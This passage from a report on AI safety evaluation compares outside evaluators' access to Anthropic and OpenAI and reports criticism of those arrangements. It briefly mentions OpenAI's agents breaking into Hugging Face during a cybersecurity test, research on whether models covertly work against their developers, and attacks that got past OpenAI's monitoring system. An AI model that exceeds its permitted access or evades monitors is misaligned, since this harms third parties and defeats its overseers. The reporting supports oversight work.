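| Company and evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
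| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff whom assessors may interview and can withhold some information |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Internal alignment evaluations | Six weeks, with approved models, documents and researchers |
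| OpenAI: Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

By the definitions in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, evaluators working under such agreements are second-party, although the companies often call them third-party.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

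Apollo's terms show how such limits work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's announcement that OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This warns readers that evidence is missing, but an employee's account of a serious problem could still stay private.

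Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. The article quotes one of the two as saying that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

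Good access is of limited use without enough people to use it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Three outside researchers investigated, with six days on site in total. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

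The new arrangements also focus more on training and internal use than on products. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists no general test of ChatGPT or the applications other companies build on OpenAI's models, so those companies still have to arrange their own red teaming.

OpenAI has tentatively agreed to let METR assess its monitoring system again. If METR repeats the attacks that worked in October and searches for new ones, the assessment could show whether the repairs work.
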